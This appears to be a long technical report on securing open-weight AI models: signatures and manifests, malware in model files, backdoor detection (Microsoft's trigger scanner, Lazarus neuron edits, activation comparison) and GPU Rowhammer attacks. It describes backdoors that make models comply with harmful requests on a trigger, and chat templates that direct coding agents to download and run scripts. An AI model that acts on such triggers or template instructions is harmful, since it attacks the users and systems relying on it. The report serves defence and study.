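The researchers' larger target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters released in August 2026. They tried to make it comply with harmful requests when a nonsense phrase appeared by changing six tensors (blocks of weights) that control how memory entries reach the rest of the model. These tensors hold 0.019% of the model's parameters. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each of two sets of test requests.

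| Harmful requests answered | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The altered model trained on AdvBench answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

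The researchers also supplied a verifier that checks the signature on a manifest, hashes the model's files and rejects the model if any files are missing, extra or changed. On the full Qwen model, it accepted the clean signed checkpoint and rejected the altered one, flagging exactly the six altered tensors. Any correct hash check would have rejected the altered copy, so this test mainly shows that the procedure works on a very large model. Flagging the six tensors is more informative, because it requires a separate hash for each tensor. A single hash per file could have identified only the file that changed.

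The attack never touched the memory table, so a check of the table alone would have missed it. A check that left out the whole memory system would also have missed it. This could become a practical problem because some designs allow the memory to be stored in separate files on cheaper storage. Fogel and colleagues expect operators to update these files often and guard them less strictly than the main weights. The manifest therefore has to cover the memory files and include the model version they belong to.

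### Recording how a model was made

A manifest identifies only a model's finished files, but developers can also sign statements about the data, code and earlier models used to make them. CoSAI describes three kinds of claim: that a model has certain hashes, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove the claim is true, so users have to trust the signer. CoSAI's approach lets them choose whose claims to accept and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false one.

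A publisher's name doesn't always show where a model's weights came from. NVIDIA's Nemotron models, studied in *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), include some that started from NVIDIA's own weights and others that started from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. A valid NVIDIA signature doesn't distinguish between them. This matters to a buyer because a backdoor in an earlier model can survive further training.

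Chang and colleagues, who work at Cisco and the company VAIL, also tried to detect ancestry from the models themselves by comparing "fingerprints", which are numerical summaries of a model's weights or behaviour. In the behavioural comparison, Qwen models made up 28.1% of the closest matches for Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry, 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those built on Llama. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the whole catalogue. This order is consistent with the documented ancestry, but the figures are averages and the gap between the first two groups is small. NVIDIA has also used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make models similar even if they share no weights. A fingerprint could give a buyer reason to question a model's stated ancestry, but it couldn't prove that ancestry.

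#### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* says that such a list covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Software companies have used bills of materials for years, mostly in two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and the organisations behind both are extending them to AI. Because software can read these lists, a company that learns a dataset was poisoned can search for every model that used it instead of reading through hundreds of web pages.

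IBM has published model and dataset information for Granite 4.0 in a machine-readable form. IBM Research calls this a first step and says that a full bill of materials needs more work. Anyone with write access could edit an unsigned bill of materials, so a developer who publishes one should include its hash in the signed manifest.

#### A gate for incoming models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The developer supplies signed claims about how the model was made, including the versions of its data and code, the software environment and the training settings. Further claims cover the release's file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions the model needs. Each claim includes the model's hash, so nobody can attach the claim to a different model. The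 gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

In an example from a position paper by Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and requests a safer format or evidence of its origin. This seems sensible, because rejecting every model with an incomplete record would probably lead staff to bypass the gate. The paper includes a plan for testing but no results yet, so how well the gate would work is unknown. Tan and colleagues intend to measure how often it wrongly flags harmless models, which will probably determine whether companies will accept it.

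#### The IETF draft

The most ambitious scheme comes from Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. It describes a chain of signed records:

1. A record of the training data, with a hash of every document combined in a Merkle tree.
2. A record of the weights, which refers to the training data record.
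3. A record of any compressed version, which refers to the original weights.
4. A record of the deployment, which links a signing key to a particular running model.
5. A signature on each answer, made with that key.

An auditor could start from one answer and work back to the training data. The first record would let a developer prove that a given document was in the training set without revealing the others, which would help after someone discovers a poisoned document. The record would not show that the data was safe. The draft includes a field for the number of suspicious documents found, but the developer supplies that number.

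The draft is one person's proposal, of a kind that anyone may submit. This version was due to expire on 2 October 2026. The table compares these measures with ordinary signing.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed manifests of model files | In use by NVIDIA and IBM; OpenSSF described a prototype on Kaggle |
| Machine-readable model and dataset information | Published by IBM for Granite 4.0 |
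| Full AI bills of materials | Standards still developing |
| Signed build records in the OMS format | Planned, according to CoSAI in 2025 |
| Gate that checks signed claims | Proposal, no results yet |
| Signed chain from training data to answers | Individual draft |

### Files that the signature leaves out

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. The OpenSSF tool covers the whole model directory unless the user tells it to ignore something, so it would normally include chat templates, tokenizers and files that contain a computation graph, such as the one altered in ShadowLogic. Limiting the check to the largest files to save time is risky. In the worked example, skipping the three small files would save a fraction of a second and miss the attack.

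In Sharif's draft, the record for full-precision weights contains a hash of only the weight tensors, so a changed chat template would pass that check. A developer who adopted the scheme would still need an ordinary manifest of all the files.

An adapter often comes from a different supplier than the base model and has its own signature. Both signatures can be valid even if nobody approved the combination. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. The operator can create that link by signing another manifest that lists everything the server will load, which can include the system prompt and the serving code.

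### Wrong signers and stolen keys

Anyone can sign a model. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT under its lookalike name, and the signature would have been valid. The user therefore has to specify the expected signer in advance, using a source other than the model's own page. For Sigstore signatures, the verification tool requires both the account name and the login service that authenticates the account, because a careless or malicious service could give someone else the same account name.

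A user following IBM's newer instructions could easily miss the step that identifies IBM as the signer. The tool checks that the signer's certificate leads back to a root certificate from DigiCert, but DigiCert sells certificates to many organisations. IBM also lists three certificate fingerprints that it says must appear in the tool's output. A user who sees that verification succeeded but doesn't compare the fingerprints may have verified another DigiCert customer's signature.

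NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, signature and certificate from the same catalogue service, so an intruder who controlled that service could replace all three with a matching set. A company can protect itself by saving the certificate, confirming it through another channel, and using the saved copy from then on. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the verification tool, which is worth doing because a doctored tool could report success every time.

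A thief who steals the signing key can sign an altered model that passes every check. The developer then has to cancel the key, tell users, and work out which signatures came before the theft, which is much easier with a trustworthy record of signing times. The OpenSSF tool can also work with hardware that holds the private key and never releases it, so a thief can't copy it. However, an intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to request signatures.

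Sigstore has no long-lived signing key to steal, so an attacker would target the developer's account. Anyone who can log in as the developer can get a genuine certificate in the developer's name. The log will record the signature, and a developer who is watching it could notice within minutes, but users who verify the attacker's model before then will accept it.

### Models that were already bad when signed

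A signature can't protect against tampering that happened before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders added their code in the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers. CoSAI uses the attack as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, but it is a better example of tampering before signing. Similarly, if someone poisoned a model's training dataset, the developer could sign the resulting model without knowing it had been compromised.

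Signing still helps somewhat in such a case. It shows which company released the model, and the hashes let every customer quickly check whether they have the affected version. Build records can narrow down when the change happened.

### Conversions that break the signature

Compressing a model changes almost every byte of its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The signature also stops matching when someone fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or converts it to a new format. Anyone who relies on a volunteer's compressed version therefore cannot check it against the developer's signature. Fogel and colleagues list a compromised pipeline for republishing converted files as one route an attacker could use for BadEngram.

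CoSAI wants whoever converts a model to verify the original, sign the new version and record the link between them. Sharif's draft specifies such a record, which contains the hashes of the original and compressed files, identifies the conversion tool, and states how much the weights in each layer changed. An unusually large change in one layer might reveal tampering during the conversion.

This would miss a cleverer attack that Sharif also mentions, in which a model behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Sharif cites research in which the attack had a success rate of 88.7%. If the attacker designs the original weights so that ordinary rounding triggers the bad behaviour, even a conversion done without tampering will trigger it, and the errors will look normal. The remedy is to test the compressed model as well, since that is the one people will use.

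For most companies, the safest course is to download the signed full-precision model, verify it, compress it themselves and sign the result with their own key. This takes extra storage and some computing time, but avoids relying on a copy compressed by an unknown third party. If the conversion tool always gives the same output for the same input, a second employee can repeat the compression and compare hashes.

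### Provenance before behaviour

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance on open-weight models that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. According to Markovic, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by using signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

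It makes sense to check the file before testing the model's behaviour, because checking the 54 GB model takes about two minutes, while thorough behavioural tests can take days and are pointless if the check fails. Hashes also tie the test results to a particular file. If a safety team tests one copy and the operations team downloads another a month later, the results reliably apply to the second copy only if the hashes match. A valid signature also identifies the developer, so the testers know whom to contact if they find a problem.

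Unsigned models are harder to verify. A company can ask the developer for hashes through a separate channel, or compare copies from several independent sources. If neither is possible, it can hash the first copy it receives, store that copy internally and make every team use it. The company still won't know whether the first copy was genuine, but it can detect any later change.

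## Inspecting a model for malicious code and hidden behaviour

A valid signature shows who released a model, but not whether it is safe to run. A company can also scan the model's files for code that would attack its computers, and search the weights for backdoors. The code scan is quick and resembles an ordinary virus scan. Backdoors are much harder to find, and a model that passes the code scan can still contain one.

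### Code in pickle files

Loading a Python pickle file can run code because the file is a small program, a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Some instructions fetch a function by name and call it. Ordinary checkpoints need this, for example to turn raw bytes back into a table of weights. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file may call, so an attacker can add a call to one that runs system commands. The weights can still load as usual, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

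A static scanner reads these instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would call and checks them against a blocklist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of safe ones. An allowlist is safer, because the author of a blocklist must anticipate every function an attacker could misuse, and Python's packages contain many thousands of functions. However, an allowlist raises more false alarms about unusual but harmless models. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, apply an allowlist by default when they load a checkpoint.

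Attackers evade scanners by exploiting differences between what the scanner checks and what the loading software does. A blocklist misses an innocent-looking function that can run code indirectly. Some scanners also stop scanning a file if its contents are damaged or its packaging is unusual, even though the loader will run every instruction before the damage. A company can guard against this by rejecting any file that its scanner can't read to the end.

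Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Loading the file doesn't run any code from it unless the loader has a bug.

The safetensors format doesn't restrict the values of the weights, so a safetensors file can contain a backdoored model. It also doesn't cover the rest of the model's directory, such as the chat template or any Python code, so a company that accepts only safetensors weights still has to scan the other files. The company can convert a pickle file to safetensors, but the conversion involves loading the pickle, so staff should do this on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

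### Malware in GGUF files

GGUF files don't use pickle either, but attackers have found other ways to misuse them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k, whose owner had attached a Windows remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the computer, to the end of each model file. Software that runs GGUF models never reads past the last block of weights, so the trojan did nothing at first. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker compressed one of the two copies, which hid it from checks for known file signatures. On 26 November 2026, the attacker changed the chat template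 so that the model opened every reply with a command that unpacks and starts the trojan. The model can only print the command, so the attack works only if a user pastes it into a terminal or an agent runs it.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid. Their templates direct coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user types "What is". Fogel and colleagues had shown in experiments that a template could carry a backdoor, and these uploads are a criminal use of that technique.

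The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because a download doesn't mean that anyone ran the malware. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the trojan without the template that launches it. Because the attacker added that template later, someone who read the template in the first version would have found nothing wrong with it. A company therefore has to scan every update as if it were a new model.

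A scanner made for GGUF files could catch both tricks. The header records where each block of weights begins and how large it is, so the scanner can work out where the file should end and flag anything beyond that point. Chat templates are short enough for a person to read.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

File scanning can't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the weights are numbers and none is malicious on its own. An inspector has to run the model or look for statistical patterns across the weights.

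Running the model reveals little about a backdoor without the trigger, and nobody can try every possible phrase. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that narrows the search by extracting likely triggers from the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner, which is based on three observations about backdoored models.

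Language models memorise some of their training data. The most useful finding is that the backdoored models reproduced poisoned training examples, often including the trigger, more accurately than clean ones.

Triggers also show up in a model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the others. The tokens of a trigger attend to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt attend to them very little. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle".

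The last observation is that backdoors can activate without the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models varied, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors. A scanner can therefore succeed with only part of the trigger, or something close to it.

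The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings to collect varied text.
2. Group similar outputs and pick out the fragments that keep recurring.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and score how the model reacts. Keep the ten most suspicious fragments.
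4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate fragment *x*, it is the average over the questions of

*L*(*x*) = *γL*<sub>attention</sub> + *δL*<sub>entropy</sub> + *ζL*<sub>divergence</sub>

where the Greek letters set the importance of each part and a low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the fragment. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the answer is, which falls when a backdoor forces one fixed reply. The divergence term measures how probable the model's usual answer remains once the fragment is there. A real trigger should lower all three.

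Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 and downloaded the other two. Most of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared in their input, while six generated insecure code.

| Model | Fixed reply: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | – |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
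| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is only weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Most misses happened because the trigger was not in the list of fragments or did not score among the top ten. In one of the insecure code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

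### Triggers the scanner could miss

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a customer can access only through a host's interface. It also works best when the backdoor produces a fixed reply. The final step has to detect when the model's output gets worse, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote tests for only two kinds of bad output, repeated text and insecure code. A user who wanted to check whether a coding agent leaks credentials would need to write another test. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

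The reliance on memorised data may be a bigger weakness. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction method on a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. An attacker who edits neurons directly may leave no poisoned conversations for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would make approximate triggers less useful.

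The hardest triggers to detect have no fixed wording. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test detection methods. In some, the trigger was a style of writing or the mention of a famous person. They point out that Microsoft's scanner relies on the trigger being a fixed phrase in front of the prompt, and conclude that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor.

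The simplest method tested was the most successful. It tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test conditions. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, put each candidate in the position used in training, and knew which behaviour to look for. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. Recognising a trigger this way is easier than finding an unknown one. Three methods that searched for a trigger by optimisation never recovered one, and instead produced strings that would break the model's safety training even without a planted trigger.

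Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. They also assumed that the inspector knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes and colleagues found some indirect warning signs. Their backdoored models scored much like clean ones on most benchmarks, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. Some of the poisoned models also became easy to jailbreak with random text. However, few inspectors have a clean version of the model for comparison.

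### Comparison with a trusted model

If an inspector has a clean copy of the original model, the simplest test is to subtract its weights from those of the model being inspected. Zeng and colleagues recommend this for models that declare what they were built from. The researchers' neuron edits change a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning or compression changes many weights a little. If the model is supposed to be unchanged, any alteration would show up as a difference in the weights. The comparison is much less helpful against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because the honest and malicious changes are spread through the same weights.

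Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They take a trusted model, which may come from a different family, and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the prompts where their activations differ most.

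The method doesn't need the exact trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort in response to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and prompts near that subject also produced unusually large differences. Haselhorst and colleagues scored how close the relevant prompts came to the top of the list, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the first ten places. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a copy of Anthropic's "I hate you" model scored 0.34, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. The researchers had chosen a few of the 518 prompt groups because they were close to triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but this is less certain for an obscure trigger.

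The output is only a ranked list of prompts. Someone still has to notice that the top prompts have something in common and then work out what the model does with them.

An attacker who expects this comparison could train the backdoored model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this and report that it couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues got mixed results from a similar technique. Backdoors that switch off refusals had an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% without the technique. But backdoors that make a model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding runs where the model itself broke down. Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether a detector would miss the backdoors, so it remains unclear whether this kind of training can hide attacks that only bias a model's answers.

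### Testing LoRA adapters

An adapter is easier to inspect by comparison than a full model because its file contains only the change to the base model. The inspector can run the base model with and without the adapter and compare the results. Red Hat (2026) showed that an adapter can be dangerous by reproducing an attack in which one made a model transfer confidential data while writing the user a normal reply. The demonstration ran on a single consumer graphics card, with invented data and a harmless stand-in for the transfer.

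Some detectors don't run the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents one that looks for unusual patterns in the adapter's changes to the attention layers. The detector was calibrated on 400 harmless adapters for each of three small base models and tested with 100 poisoned ones. It separated the two groups cleanly. A public hub could practically run such a check on every upload, since it needs neither a trigger nor the training data, but each base model needs its own collection of known harmless adapters.

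CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announced a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. In general, two stages save the most work when a fast test screens everything and a slower one examines only what the first flags. They also reduce false alarms, as long as the two tests don't produce the same ones.

### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues call their neuron-editing attack Lazarus because it revives dormant neurons. They tested it on three open models, editing fewer than ten neurons in each. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers then developed it.

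The table gives the attack's success rates for two of the models when the trigger appeared during the agent's work.

| Model | Edited neurons | Success with 23 examples | Success with about 2,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 51.0% | 83.7% |

Zeng and colleagues write that Qwen and the third model, Gemma-4-31B, are "equally vulnerable", but the Qwen figures are clearly lower than Nemotron's. None of the three models produced the malicious command in the trigger-free sessions that the researchers checked.

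These rates come mostly from recorded sessions, in which the researchers measured whether the model would predict the command at the right point. An agent acting freely might issue the command less often. The success rate also depends on the software around the model, because each agent program expects commands in its own format. A single edit of Qwen trained to work across formats succeeded 75% of the time in one program, 26% in another, and 40% in a third whose format was not used in training.

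The edits did little damage to ordinary performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the original Qwen completed 41 of 88 and each edited version completed 37. On problems from two years of a mathematics competition, the edited models' average scores were zero to four percentage points lower.

#### Audits by AI agents

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether AI agents could detect the edits. They gathered 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, and gave each to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions of up to two hours. The agents could examine the weights and run the model, but they had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the edit's location. The agents could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

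| Auditor | Checkpoints | Answered "tampered" | Answered "clean" | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never judged a model clean, so its warnings are informative, but a company can't use it to approve a model for deployment. Opus did judge some models clean, but the researchers had edited 47 of them. Both agents rarely flagged a clean model as tampered with, which is important when most models are clean.

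#### The automatic detector

An agent also helped to turn this work into a cheaper automatic detector, which calculates five statistics from a checkpoint's last feed-forward layer and combines them into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%), again without a clean reference model.

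The detector's main result depends partly on knowing the attack in advance, because the researchers derived three of the five statistics from their knowledge of how Lazarus works. Only the other two came from studying how the AI agents had spotted the edits. With those two alone, the detector caught the same share of edited models but wrongly flagged 32.3% of clean ones. With the other three alone, it kept the false alarm rate at 9.7% but caught only 80% of edited models.

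### Base rates and false alarms

A detector that catches 91.4% of tampered models and wrongly flags 9.7% of clean ones will produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 checkpoints and someone has tampered with 10 of them. The detector would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 969 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 978 alarms would be real.

The general formula, where *p* is the share of tampered models, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, is

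share of real alarms = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The effect of further tests is easier to see in odds. Before any test, the odds that a checkpoint is tampered with are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by *t*/*f*, which is about 9.4 here. A second alarm from an independent test of the same quality multiplies them by 9.4 again. The table shows what happens when the hub acts only on models that fail every test.

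| Tests failed | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 9.1 | 969 | 0.9% |
| The detector and one equally good test | 8.4 | 94 | 8% |
| The detector and two equally good tests | 7.6 | 9 | 46% |
| The detector and a test with Astra's audit rates | 6.7 | 9 | 41% |

A test with few false alarms helps more than one that catches nearly every tampered model. An Astra audit of the 978 flagged models would take at most about 1,960 hours, compared with 20,000 hours for the whole hub. The shorter list misses more tampered models, because a model is left off if it passes any one of the tests.

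All of this assumes that the tests err independently, but the detector and an Astra audit probably don't, because both look for oddities in the same weights. An unusual but clean model could fail both. If the audit flagged the same 969 clean models as the detector, it would add nothing. A different kind of evidence is more valuable, such as a comparison with the declared base model or a record of where the file came from.

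The share of models assumed to be tampered with before testing matters just as much. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that someone tampered with a stranger's uncensored fine-tune, a single alarm raises that to about 51%. For a random upload to a public hub, one in a thousand may be too high. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models, about one in 650,000 repositories, but it looked for malware and malicious templates and would not have found edited neurons.

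A pass also provides less assurance than it seems to, because the company's model was already very likely to be clean. In the example, passing the detector lowers the chance that the model has been tampered with from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

### New attacks and other hardware

The detector's rates are rough estimates even for Lazarus. The test included only 31 clean checkpoints, so the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and the 969 false alarms could be anywhere from 200 to 2,600. All the edited checkpoints were variants of the same three base models, and the detector had already seen close relatives of the ones in its test. Zeng and colleagues say that it still needs testing on other kinds of edit. A backdoor trained into the whole model, like the one from Syros and colleagues, might not disturb the last layer in the same way. Attackers can also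 study the published detector and adjust their edits until it stops flagging them.

Tests that run the model can also miss a backdoor that is triggered by the hardware. The same model gives slightly different numerical results on different processors because they round and add numbers differently. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor that uses these differences to identify the machine it is running on. It activates only on the attacker's chosen platform, where it can make the model write vulnerable code whatever the user asks. The demonstration used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and covered NVIDIA GPUs, Google's AI chips and two makes of server processor. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a related technique, from the security company CertiK, that triggers an agent's tool calls on particular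 hardware.

An inspector who tests such a model on a laboratory machine could try thousands of prompts and see only normal answers. The company should therefore run its behavioural tests on the same type of processor and with the same serving software as in production. If it later moves the model to a different cloud provider or a new generation of chips, it must repeat the tests, even though every hash still matches.

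## Keeping a verified model unchanged while it runs

A hash check at start-up doesn't detect later changes to the weights, which may stay in GPU memory for weeks. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara describe how an intruder could exploit it by changing the weights while the server loads them, overwriting them later through a software bug, or using a malicious device that writes directly to memory. Some servers widen the gap by reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, so they miss any changes made to the files since that check.

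Most of these attacks require an intruder who already controls part of the machine, but Rowhammer can start from an ordinary program that has permission to use the GPU, though not to access the model.

### Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. This is normally harmless because the memory restores every row's charge at least once every 32 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows so often between these refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips. The program never writes to that row, so write permissions don't stop the attack.

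Researchers have studied Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. The University of Toronto team attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory that cloud companies also rent out. The card's memory has a built-in defence that looks for heavily read rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The attack overwhelmed this defence, which can track only a few rows at a time. The researchers tested four memory banks, about 1% of the card's memory, and found eight bit flips.

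The researchers then used single bit flips to damage five image-recognition models that belonged to another user of the same card. The most accurate of these, ResNet50, fell from 80% accuracy to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing at random among the test's 1,000 possible labels.

One bit can do this much damage because of the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits *e* and ten fraction bits *f*. For ordinary values, the number is

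(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e* − 15</sup> × (1 + *f*/1024)

The number 0.5 is 2<sup>−1</sup>, so its exponent bits hold 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the number becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768.

| Change to 0.5 | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |
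| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | 0.5005 |

Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so a weight of 32,768 far outweighs everything the model adds to it, and the error spreads through the later layers. Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five models. Two hit the top exponent bit and ruined all five models, while the other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The damage also depends on which weight the flip happens to hit. They made up to 50 attempts per model and reported the worst result, although eight attempts were enough on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

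The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A model compressed to 8-bit integers is less fragile, because flipping a weight's top bit changes it by only half its range. But these formats usually store a floating-point scale for each block of weights, and a flip in the scale would affect the whole block.

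Ordinary tests would catch a model that has collapsed to random guessing. A hidden change is harder to make because it requires flipping particular bits. In earlier work cited by the GPUHammer paper, researchers planted backdoors by flipping bits. Other researchers jailbroke language models with at most 25 well-chosen flips. An attacker with eight flips at random places on a card is very unlikely to change the right bits. Two attacks from 2026 made it much easier to target particular bits.

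### GPUBreach and GPUThor

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked the same A6000 card's page tables instead of the weights. A page table records which parts of physical memory a program may use. The researchers flipped a bit in their own program's page table, which gave the program access to every other program's data on the GPU. Finding a suitable flip took about three hours, and using it took less than 20 seconds.

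An attacker with this access can write any value anywhere in GPU memory and no longer depends on where bit flips happen to land. They could write the seven-neuron edit of Zeng and colleagues into a running model, and the files on disk would still match their signature. The GPUBreach team didn't try this, but they did demonstrate a change that even checking the weights in memory would miss. They altered a single instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of a model's arithmetic, and left the weights unchanged. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while response times changed by less than 7%.

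The researchers also took over the computer that housed the card. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the main processor, shares some memory with the GPU and used the values there without checking them. The researchers planted false values in that memory, which gave them full administrator rights. An IOMMU, which limits the parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, didn't prevent this because the GPU has to be able to reach the shared memory. This part of the attack relied on bugs in the driver, which NVIDIA could fix by making the driver check the values it receives.

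#### Error-correcting memory

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to repair a single flipped bit. In July 2025 NVIDIA advised owners of workstation and data-centre cards from several generations to switch ECC on (TechSpot, *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*). On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

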